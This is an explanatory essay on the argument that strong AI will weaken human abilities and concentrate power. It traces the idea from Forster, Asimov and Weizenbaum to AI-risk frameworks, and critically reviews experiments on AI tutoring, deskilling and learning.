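# Loss of Human Abilities and Concentration of Power under Strong AI

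## The argument, its origins and the claims it consists of

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. One of the oldest worries about it is that it would leave most people less able and less powerful. The argument makes two claims. The first is that people who rely on AI to create, calculate and reason will lose the ability to do these things themselves. The second is that the wealth and power AI brings will gather in a small elite, leaving most of humanity with no influence over how it lives. Together, the claims imply that most people would be unable to run their own affairs and that the elite would have no reason to let them try.

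The claim about lost abilities and the claim about concentrated power require different evidence. An experiment on students who do their homework with a chatbot can provide evidence about skills but not about who will own the data centres, and a fall in wages as a share of national income is not evidence about whether people have lost skills. Writers who make the argument often combine the two claims, so a reader has to separate them before judging it.

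### Terms, and what AI can do in December 2026

The philosopher John Searle used the phrase "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. The argument about abilities and power does not depend on that thesis. A machine that does an accountant's work better and more cheaply has the same effect on her job, and on how much she practices bookkeeping, whether or not it has a mind.

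As of December 2026, AI meets the standard of Strong AI in some fields but not in others. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). AI does less well at open-ended research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, September 2026), and PPC Land reported more than a billion monthly users for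 Google's app (*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, October 2026). Most of this is probably light use. In a Gallup survey of US employees, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

Three further terms describe what might happen to a person who uses AI a lot. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to a tool or another person. Writing a shopping list is cognitive offloading, and so is relying on a spouse to remember birthdays. A person who offloads a task may still be able to do it unaided, as when someone loses a shopping list but remembers the groceries. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. Failure to acquire a skill is never learning it, because AI did the work during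 the years when the person would have learned. An engineer whose algebra has gone rusty can usually get it back with some effort, and can still teach a beginner in the meantime. A generation that never learned algebra would have to learn it from scratch, and none of its members could teach it to others.

### Six claims and what would test them

The argument breaks down into these claims:

1. Using AI lowers people's unaided ability, meaning how well they perform a task when no AI is available.
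2. Human creation becomes poorer or more uniform.
3. Society's shared knowledge shrinks.
4. Income and wealth move to the people who own AI.
5. People who are no longer needed economically lose political power.
6. The two halves reinforce each other.

The claim that AI weakens people's unaided abilities has the cleanest test. Researchers would randomly assign some people from a group of similar skill to work with AI for some months, then take the AI away from everyone and compare their performance. If the AI users do worse than those who practised without it, that supports the claim; otherwise it counts against it. Neither the quality of their work with AI nor how dependent they say they feel settles the question. Researchers also have to test experienced people and learners separately, since an experienced surgeon may keep a skill that a trainee would never have formed. Popular statements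 of the claim usually ignore these requirements. In a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a project that collects expert opinion on technology, one contributor asserted that calculators have left most people unable to do very simple sums and that navigation apps have eroded their sense of direction. The contributor expected AI to have the same effect on far more of daily life, but offered no measurements.

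Creation has to be measured by both quality and variety, because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a hundred people write stories with help from the same model. Readers might rate each story above its author's usual work, yet the stories might resemble one another much more than before, an effect called homogenisation. Either a drop in quality or a loss of variety would support the claim as worded. But to show that people's own creative ability has declined, an experimenter would have to ask the same people to write without AI afterwards. If their stories are immediately as varied as before, their own ability to write varied stories has not declined.

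The claim about shared knowledge concerns a community, and good test scores for its members cannot refute it. It would gain support if people stopped adding to the common stock, by answering fewer questions in public, say, or correcting fewer errors in reference works, and if nothing that AI contributed made up the difference. Growth in what people can look up, check and rely on would count against it. (In a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar the stock can fall to zero, a state they call knowledge collapse.)

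For income, the usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. A lasting fall as AI spreads, with the gains going to a small number of shareholders, would support the claim. Wages that kept pace with output would be evidence against it. A fall in the labour share would not be enough to support the claim by itself, because in a country where everybody held an equal stake in the AI companies, the share could collapse without making anyone poor.

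Political power is the hardest of the six to observe, because no society has yet had a majority whose work nobody needed. The evidence has to come from partial cases. The claim looks stronger if governments neglect people who are no longer useful as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and weaker if pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, keep getting their way at elections. Researchers call the slow loss of political power "gradual disempowerment".

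If the loss of abilities and the concentration of power reinforce each other, people who lose skills should later lose bargaining power or political voice as a result, or people who lose their place in the economy should then stop learning. Evidence that both trends occurred in the same decade would not be enough to show that one caused the other.

Much of the argument would hold even if some of its claims were false. If AI left everyone's skills intact, a superb translator would still earn nothing once a machine translated as well for pennies, so the claim about income would stand. People could still forget how to reason even if governments taxed AI profits and shared them out equally. Neither claim depends on art becoming more uniform, which would be a loss by itself. Shared knowledge can also shrink while everyone keeps their skills, if people take their questions to a private chatbot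 and no longer publish the answers.

The political claim depends on the part of the economic claim that says people's work has become unnecessary. It does not require people to be poor. If AI profits paid for a generous income for everyone, people would live comfortably, but the worry about power would remain because someone else could stop the payments. The reinforcement claim is the only one that requires something in each half of the argument to be true.

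Pessimists describe an end state of enfeeblement, in which humanity depends on AI and can no longer run its own affairs. A drop of a few points on a test taken without AI would confirm the first claim, but it would be a far smaller loss than enfeeblement.

### Where the idea came from

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", published in November 1909, contains nearly all of the first half of the argument, the loss of human abilities. Humanity lives underground, each person in a separate room, and a giant machine supplies everything from air to conversation. The people who maintain it know only their own small parts, and nobody understands the whole any longer. When the Machine begins to fail, the apparatus for repairing it fails too, and civilisation dies with it. Forster's contribution was to single out the ability to repair what everyone depends on as the skill whose loss turns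 comfort into catastrophe. The story has no elite in the sense used in later versions of the argument, because the committees in charge are as helpless as everyone else.

Isaac Asimov narrowed the loss to arithmetic in "The Feeling of Power" (1958). In a future at war, computers do all the calculating and people do not know that humans can. A low-ranking technician works out how to multiply on paper by studying how the machines do it, and the generals see a use for him because men would be cheaper than computers for steering missiles. The people in the story never learned arithmetic, so this is failure to acquire a skill rather than deskilling. Although the story is a cautionary tale, one curious man recovers the skill in it.

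In the same year, the British sociologist Michael Young published *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, a satire that deals with the second half of the argument. It imagines a United Kingdom that uses schooling and selection to rank people by merit, defined as IQ plus effort, and so divides into a governing elite and an underclass without a voice. Young's elite holds its place because it is abler than the rest, whereas the elite in the argument about AI holds its place by owning machines and might be no cleverer than anyone else. The book ends in 2034 with a revolt by the majority, but Young did not have to ask whether a revolt could succeed if nobody needed the rebels' labour.

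Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up both themes outside fiction. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was unsettled that many users believed it empathized with them. According to Just Tech's short digest of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated deciding, which is computation and can therefore be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotion as well as calculation. He concluded that people should never leave important decisions to computers, even if AI proved possible. This moral objection would hold even if nobody lost a skill by handing decisions over.

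Weizenbaum's thoughts on dependence bear more directly on the argument. In a passage reprinted after his death in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he wrote that once a computer is deeply enough built into a structure, no one can remove it without wrecking the structure, so introducing it may be an "irreversible commitment". He thought post-war society could have survived without computers, and that government and business had made them essential by adopting them so eagerly.

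Kevin Kelly, of the magazine *Wired*, replied by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which made just as much sense. Modern society could not do without printing or writing either, and Kelly thought both had left people better off, even though they left an oral culture behind. His substitution refutes any argument that infers harm from dependence alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim about unaided ability, because a printed book preserves someone's reasoning for the reader to follow, while an AI model can do the reasoning and supply the result. Whether this harms the reader has to be measured, since the analogy with printing cannot settle it.

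Weizenbaum also thought that computers helped preserve existing power. When ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, asked him whether the computer was creating a technical elite, he called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". His example was a banking system he had helped design for the Bank of America about 25 years earlier. The number of cheques was growing fast, and without computers, he said, the banks might have had to decentralise or find some other social invention. Computers let them carry on as before, so power stayed where it was or became more entrenched. The example illustrates the argument's claim about power but not its claim about lost abilities, since the banks' customers didn't lose any. It also depends on a guess about what the banks would have done without computers.

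The two halves of the argument appear together in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

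Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and distinguishes two cases. In one, people let the machines decide. Because machine-made decisions bring better results, people hand over more of them, without any coup, until the system is too complex for any human to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. In the other, a "tiny elite" of humans keeps control. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work, so everyone else is a burden on it. A ruthless elite might kill the rest, and a milder one might use propaganda or other techniques to lower the birth rate. A kind one would meet everyone's needs and provide wholesome hobbies, and people would live, perhaps happily, as domestic animals.

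In this passage, dependence and elite rule are alternatives. The combined argument claims that both will happen, which requires the extra premise that the elite keeps its own abilities, or at least its command of the machines, while everyone else loses theirs. That may happen, but owners who relied on AI as heavily as their subjects would eventually fall into the same dependence.

Joy showed the passage to friends and compared it with other views. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that in a completely free market robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life, but that governments could tax those industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. This addresses income but assumes that people still control the government that collects the tax, which the political claim puts in doubt. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes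 would come gradually and people would get used to them, a prediction that a pessimist could also accept.

### How it entered AI risk research

By 2018, both halves of the argument were familiar to technology experts. Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* reports what experts expected by 2030. The five concerns they mentioned most often included wider economic divides as AI displaces jobs, and weaker cognitive, social and survival skills as people come to depend on it. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, linked the two by writing that "Understanding is a perfect proxy for control." He argued that the less most people understand of the economy, the more easily powerful interests can control it. The canvass is good evidence of what worried experts before the current generation of AI, but not evidence that they were right.

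*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists enfeeblement among the catastrophes that AI might cause, and classes it under competition between companies rather than malicious use. In this account, a firm that keeps its human workers loses to one that replaces them, much as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. Mass unemployment follows, inequality rises, and people without work come to depend on the owners of AI systems. Even if these people are provided for, society keeps handing over functions to AI for convenience. AI also makes the world faster and more complex, so more AI may be the only workable response to the world's problems. Eventually AI does nearly all intellectual labour and people have few incentives to learn anything, so they lose their know-how and, with it, effective control.

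Much of this resembles Kaczynski's first case. Hendrycks and colleagues add an explanation of why nobody stops, which is that each company that holds back loses to one that does not, even if all of them can see where this leads. They also add a second route to lost ability, in which people never learn a skill because it no longer earns them anything, rather than losing it by using AI, as in the homework worry. The economic loss therefore comes before the loss of ability. This version of the claim of reinforcement could be tested, but the paper does not test it. An obvious objection is that people learn chess and the violin in large numbers with no prospect of being paid, though it is much less clear how many would master accountancy or structural engineering on those terms.

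Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe growing dependence on AI as a spiral. Each act of delegation is sensible on its own but makes it slightly harder to act without AI, so people delegate more. They say people could also lose the ability to notice when the AI's advice is wrong. They argue that going back becomes practically impossible past some critical threshold. They give no way to tell where that threshold lies, which is a serious gap because a society that is coping well could be just short of it. They also argue that people who lose economic leverage lose political and social influence, and that the owners of AI could turn concentrated wealth into concentrated political power.

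The elite could also be a group of countries rather than a class within one. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a short essay that links cognitive dependence to global inequality, Paić and Serkin (2025) worry that a few states will control AI, as a few control nuclear weapons, because smaller countries lack the electricity and infrastructure to take part. They concede that technologies invented in rich countries have often helped poorer ones catch up. They also note that people still have the skills to return to pre-AI methods if they lose access to AI, so the loss of skills they fear is still in the future.

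The fullest catalogue of such worries is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026), which compiles 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 categories. Parts of the argument about abilities and power appear in several of these categories. Loss of human agency and autonomy covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up "cognitively enfeebled". Power centralisation covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and a neighbouring category covers inequality and worse jobs. The category for the devaluation of human effort includes both AI that undercuts the livelihoods of artists, programmers and inventors, and a culture that grows more uniform and appreciates human skill less. The six claims separate these two concerns. Shrinking shared knowledge has no category of its own. The nearest one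 concerns misinformation, which is a different problem because a community can lose knowledge without believing anything false.

A risk's inclusion in the catalogue shows only that somebody has described it. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or how severe the risks are, or how they interact. For most of the six claims, this only means looking for evidence elsewhere. The omission matters more for the claim that lost ability and lost power feed each other, because that claim is entirely about an interaction.

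## Testing whether AI help weakens learning and persistence

By late 2026, researchers had run experiments in schools, in university courses and on paid volunteers online to test whether AI weakens people's unaided abilities. They randomly chose who would work with AI, then gave everyone the same test without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, age and interest, so a gap in scores too large to be luck must come from the AI.

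The answer also depends on whether the comparison group practises alone, does nothing or learns from a human teacher. AI is much more likely to look helpful when compared with doing nothing than with practising alone. In the *StudentBench* (2026) experiment, students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

Researchers compare results from different tests, such as a fractions test and a programming quiz, by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Human tutoring raises scores by roughly 0.3 SD on average, according to research reviewed in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), so effects of this size matter in education.

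### Why surveys cannot settle the question

In a survey, Gerlich (2025), *AI Tools in Society*, found that frequent AI users did worse on critical thinking and offloaded more of their thinking than people who used AI less. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, point out that both surveys are observational, so they may not show what AI causes.

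Gerlich's correlation would look the same if AI had no effect and people who dislike hard thinking used it more. Tiredness or a dull job could also push people towards both AI and careless reasoning. The reduced effort found in the survey by Lee and colleagues does not necessarily mean lost ability. Saving effort is the purpose of a tool, and someone who puts less effort into this week's report may still be able to write next week's without help. A fall in a country's scores on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, also cannot by itself show that AI was responsible.

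*PAUSE* (2026) summarises an observational analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could most easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. A general decline in diligence would not explain why the drop in study time was concentrated in those problems. But students were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, and those who used one might have forgotten the material anyway.

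### Three experiments on fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran the experiment three times, on a total of 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that grew harder, from one step (such as 5/6 − 1/3) to three. For the first 12 problems, one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the question. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared, and the group did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Everyone earned the same regardless of score, and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers used the share of problems skipped to measure persistence.

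On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% on average and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more often, 20% of the time against 11%. A loss that large after one short session with a chatbot would be alarming, but much of it may come from how the researchers decided which participants to count.

The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who could not add fractions could copy the answers and stay in the data, while similar people in the control group were dropped. The control group shrank from 163 people to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. In effect, the researchers compared a control group that had lost its weakest members with an AI group that had kept nearly all of its own.

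Suppose that the people the researchers excluded would all have solved none of the last three problems. The control group's average would then be 120 × 0.74 ÷ 163, or about 0.54, and the AI group's would be 185 × 0.57 ÷ 191, or about 0.55, leaving almost no gap. That assumption is harsh, since some of these people may only have failed the attention check. If they would have solved a fifth of the problems on average, the control group would lead by about 0.60 to 0.56. The published averages aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, so Experiment 1 is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

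Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed Experiment 2 to remove it. All 667 participants did three easy fraction problems before anyone saw the AI. The researchers used those problems and an attention check to decide whom to exclude, so AI could no longer help anyone avoid exclusion. The two groups lost similar shares of their members, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the controls. The researchers also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions it had already seen, and removed it at the same time as they removed the other group's AI.

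This time the AI group solved 0.71 of the final problems and the control group 0.77. The difference was 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), less than half the 0.45 SD in Experiment 1. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, 0.10 against 0.07, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Taken as a whole, Experiment 2 is decent evidence of a small loss in performance but poor evidence of a loss in persistence.

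Even the small loss may be partly an artefact. The researchers encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and to take its time, and having earlier working in front of them may have helped people on the last problems. One of the three final problems also repeated a practice problem. The controls had worked it out before, whereas many AI users had probably copied the answer, so the controls may have done better on it because they remembered it, not because they understood fractions better. When Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems, a gap remained (0.85 against 0.78), although the group sizes they report for this check are slightly inconsistent.

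At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for direct answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it at all. On the final problems, which they worked on without AI, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%.

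Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Those who chose not to use it scored well above the control group's 0.77, though both groups had done the same problems without AI. Since an unused chatbot cannot have taught them fractions, the non-users were most likely keener or better at maths to begin with, and many of those who asked only for answers were less so. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but three easy sums are a poor guide to who will persist with a hard one. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

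Experiment 3 replaced fractions with reading comprehension, using questions in the style of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. After five questions with or without AI, 0.76 of the AI group's answers to the last three were right, against 0.89 for the controls, a difference of 0.42 SD. The AI group skipped 0.08 of the questions and the controls 0.01, and here the difference is too large to put down to chance. The researchers excluded a slightly larger share of the AI group than of the controls, which if anything should have flattered the AI group. They again urged only the controls to take their time, however. When the harsh assumption from Experiment 1 is applied to all three experiments, a gap survives in the second and third:

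| Group | Assigned | Counted | Reported solve rate | Solve rate if everyone excluded had scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, control | 163 | 120 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 1, AI | 191 | 185 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 2, control | 318 | 277 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Experiment 2, AI | 349 | 308 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 3, control | 97 | 83 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Experiment 3, AI | 104 | 85 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

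Skipped problems counted as wrong answers, and in each experiment the gap in skipping was about half the size of the gap in solving. Up to half of the lost performance may therefore come from people who gave up rather than people who tried and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long, and that people who never struggle with a problem may never find out that they could have solved it. They did not test either explanation. People may also have just been annoyed. Losing a machine that does all the work is a bigger letdown than losing a panel of worked examples, especially for someone paid a flat fee, and the mood might pass within the hour. The researchers tested people immediately, so they cannot say how long the effect lasts.

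The experiments also don't show that anyone lost a skill. The controls had just practised, while AI users who copied answers had not, and that difference is enough to explain a lower score. If the harm lasts, it is closer to failing to learn a skill than to losing one.

### Pupils, programmers and essay writers

Missed practice matters more when people are learning something they will need. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice, some pupils had plain GPT-4, some had a version with safeguards that guided them as a tutor would, and the rest had no AI. Pupils with the plain version solved more practice problems, but once they lost access to it, they did 17% worse than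 pupils who had never had AI, according to a Stanford University summary, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The safeguards largely removed this gap.

Guided help is AI assistance that gives hints and questions instead of finished answers. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence for it than the survey of users in Experiment 2, because pupils received the guided version at random, so keen pupils could not choose it. But the experiment is evidence only that guided help avoids a harm, and pupils might have learned as much by practising without AI.

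Adults learning on the job can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In Anthropic's summary of the results, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, so on average it learned less and saved little or no time.

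The gap was widest on debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. Practice may explain this, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The result is also relevant to the larger worry about dependence, since people who cannot debug cannot easily check code an AI has written. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, but the group without AI still scored higher on the quiz.

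Fifty-two people is a small sample, and small samples tend to exaggerate effects. An earlier pilot with 20 people produced a gap of 1.7 SD, more than twice the gap in the main experiment. The paper's best-known finding is based on even fewer people. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, each with two to seven people. Those who handed the coding or debugging to the AI averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or worked out the concepts averaged 65% or more. The best score, 86%, came from a pattern with two people. As with the fraction problems, people had chosen their own way of working.

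One way round this difficulty is to randomise the price of help rather than how people use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with no AI, expensive AI or cheap AI. Those with cheap AI consulted it more. Performance then rose by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. We would expect this order if relying on help slows learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

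Over a longer stretch of coursework, the loss can be hard to detect. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs, about half of whom were randomly assigned earlier access to an AI support system. Their homework scores rose by 2.56 points. On a midterm without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower than the others, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66. Their homework scores were no longer a good guide to what they knew, whether or not they had learned less.

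In a much more famous experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE*, those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt". Some of it seemed to linger when ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session.

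Eighteen people are too few to support a general claim about what AI does to the brain. In a published commentary on the original paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulated Kosmyna and colleagues but argued for a more conservative reading. Another difficulty is that people would be expected to show less brain activity during a task when they do less of it, as when dictating to a secretary. Worse writing afterwards, in a group large enough to measure it, would support the claim about unaided ability.

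### Trials of AI tutors

By contrast, other trials tested AI that was meant to teach. The most encouraging of three large ones from 2026 was Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 junior secondary maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths periods, while the others carried on as usual. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49.

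Those pupils also had help from teachers, who introduced each lesson, put pupils in pairs at a shared device, led a discussion and summed up at the end. Gemini asked a question to move the pupil along in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. Google has an obvious interest in the result, but it describes the teachers as essential and acknowledges that pupils who were already good at maths gained most. This also matters for the second half of the argument, because a tool that helps the strong more than the weak can raise the average while widening the gap between people.

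Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils who were behind in maths in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Randomly chosen year groups used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives guided help but withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain that other research finds for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

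Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a different estimate from the same trial, an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate for the programme, but it does not isolate the tutor's effect. Pupils talked with the AI so little that the trial can hardly show whether AI tutoring works or does harm. It does show that guided help depends on pupils asking for it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat.

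*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large public university in the US. Some sections of a course had an AI tutor and others did not. Within the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses the estimate was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Participation on the course website also fell by 0.90 SD among students with the tutor, and the estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

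Final grades are an imperfect measure of unaided ability because they often include coursework, so a student who hands in less can get a lower grade despite knowing as much as before. Still, the drop in participation suggests a way the tutor could harm learning that the shorter experiments could not have detected. Students may stop doing the readings and exercises that taught them because a tutor is available, then use it too little to make up for the lost work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the trial with another in which a little AI-powered maths practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers, so the researchers' methods or opinions are unlikely to explain the loss.

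AI help does not always weaken learning in university courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that teachers built for their own courses. Students in the classes with AI gained 0.32 SD on exams, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The exams were mostly supervised, in person, and on paper, which makes them better evidence of unaided ability than a final grade.

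Results that favour AI need the same scrutiny as results that do not. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD for British pupils who revised science with an AI platform called Medly. But 33.2% of the control group never took the final test, compared with 27.7% of the AI group. The reported gain is too large if the missing control pupils were mostly strong, and too small if they were mostly weak. The first fractions experiment had the same problem, with a larger imbalance.

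### Help that teaches and help that replaces effort

Much of this disagreement can be explained by whether the learners did the thinking that the test later measured. Pupils in Sierra Leone answered Gemini's questions and did the maths themselves. The Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 could leave the maths to the model, and the programmers who delegated their code didn't encounter the errors that would have taught them to debug. Microsoft sells AI, yet its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without structure.

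Making AI help harder to get, however, can reduce learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied a textbook passage for an exam that paid them for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who had to read alone before they could open the tutor scored 0.21 SD lower than students who could use it from the start. This does not contradict the result from Turkey, because the restriction was on when students could get help rather than on whether the tutor gave away answers.

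Motivation may explain part of the difference. The students in this experiment could earn money from what they learned. The people who did fractions were paid a flat fee and gained nothing from learning, so copying made sense. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. Office work with deadlines is more like the tasks in those two experiments than like exam revision, which is one reason to take the losses seriously even if well-motivated students do fine.

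People can also mix the two kinds of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. Most of the gains came from people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. But these people chose how to use the AI, as did the fraction solvers and programmers. The agreement among the three results is suggestive, but self-selection could explain all of them.

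AI raised later test scores in Sierra Leone, across the 19 universities and in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, but lowered them for the Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 and for the programmers. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that using AI generally lowers unaided ability. They fit better with the narrower claim that AI lowers it when people let the AI do the part they needed to practise. We cannot tell from these experiments how often that happens in ordinary life, where nobody has configured the chatbot to limit its help and a plain one is usually free.

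Most of these experiments were also very short. The fraction and reading sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the programmers took at most 75. The trial in Sierra Leone ran for eight weeks, and the one in Tennessee ran for two school years, but the Tennessee pupils barely talked to the AI. Evidence on people who have worked with AI for months, such as doctors performing colonoscopies, comes mainly from observational studies. A small loss in one session could grow over years, as each missed lesson makes the next one harder, or it could fade once people learn when not to use AI. To find out, researchers would have to keep a control group off AI for years. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though they only had to avoid it for a single session.

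## Testing whether experienced professionals lose skills

Experiments on learners cannot show whether people who already have a skill lose it once AI takes over the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason to expect such a loss, based on people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand and now only watches it may become inexperienced again. Stepping in also takes more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

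Operators stay in practice if a machine breaks down every day but not if it fails only every few years, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also doubted that people can supervise a machine well, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly know which of its decisions to overrule.

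To test whether experts lose skills when they use AI, researchers have to measure the same people before they start using it and again afterwards, on cases they handle without it. They also need to measure similar experts who never get the AI, since results can also change with the patients, the workload or the season. If a doctor has AI on some days and does worse on the days without it, she may have lost a skill or may just have got used to looking less hard. If she still does worse months after the AI is taken away, a lost skill becomes the more likely explanation.

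### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

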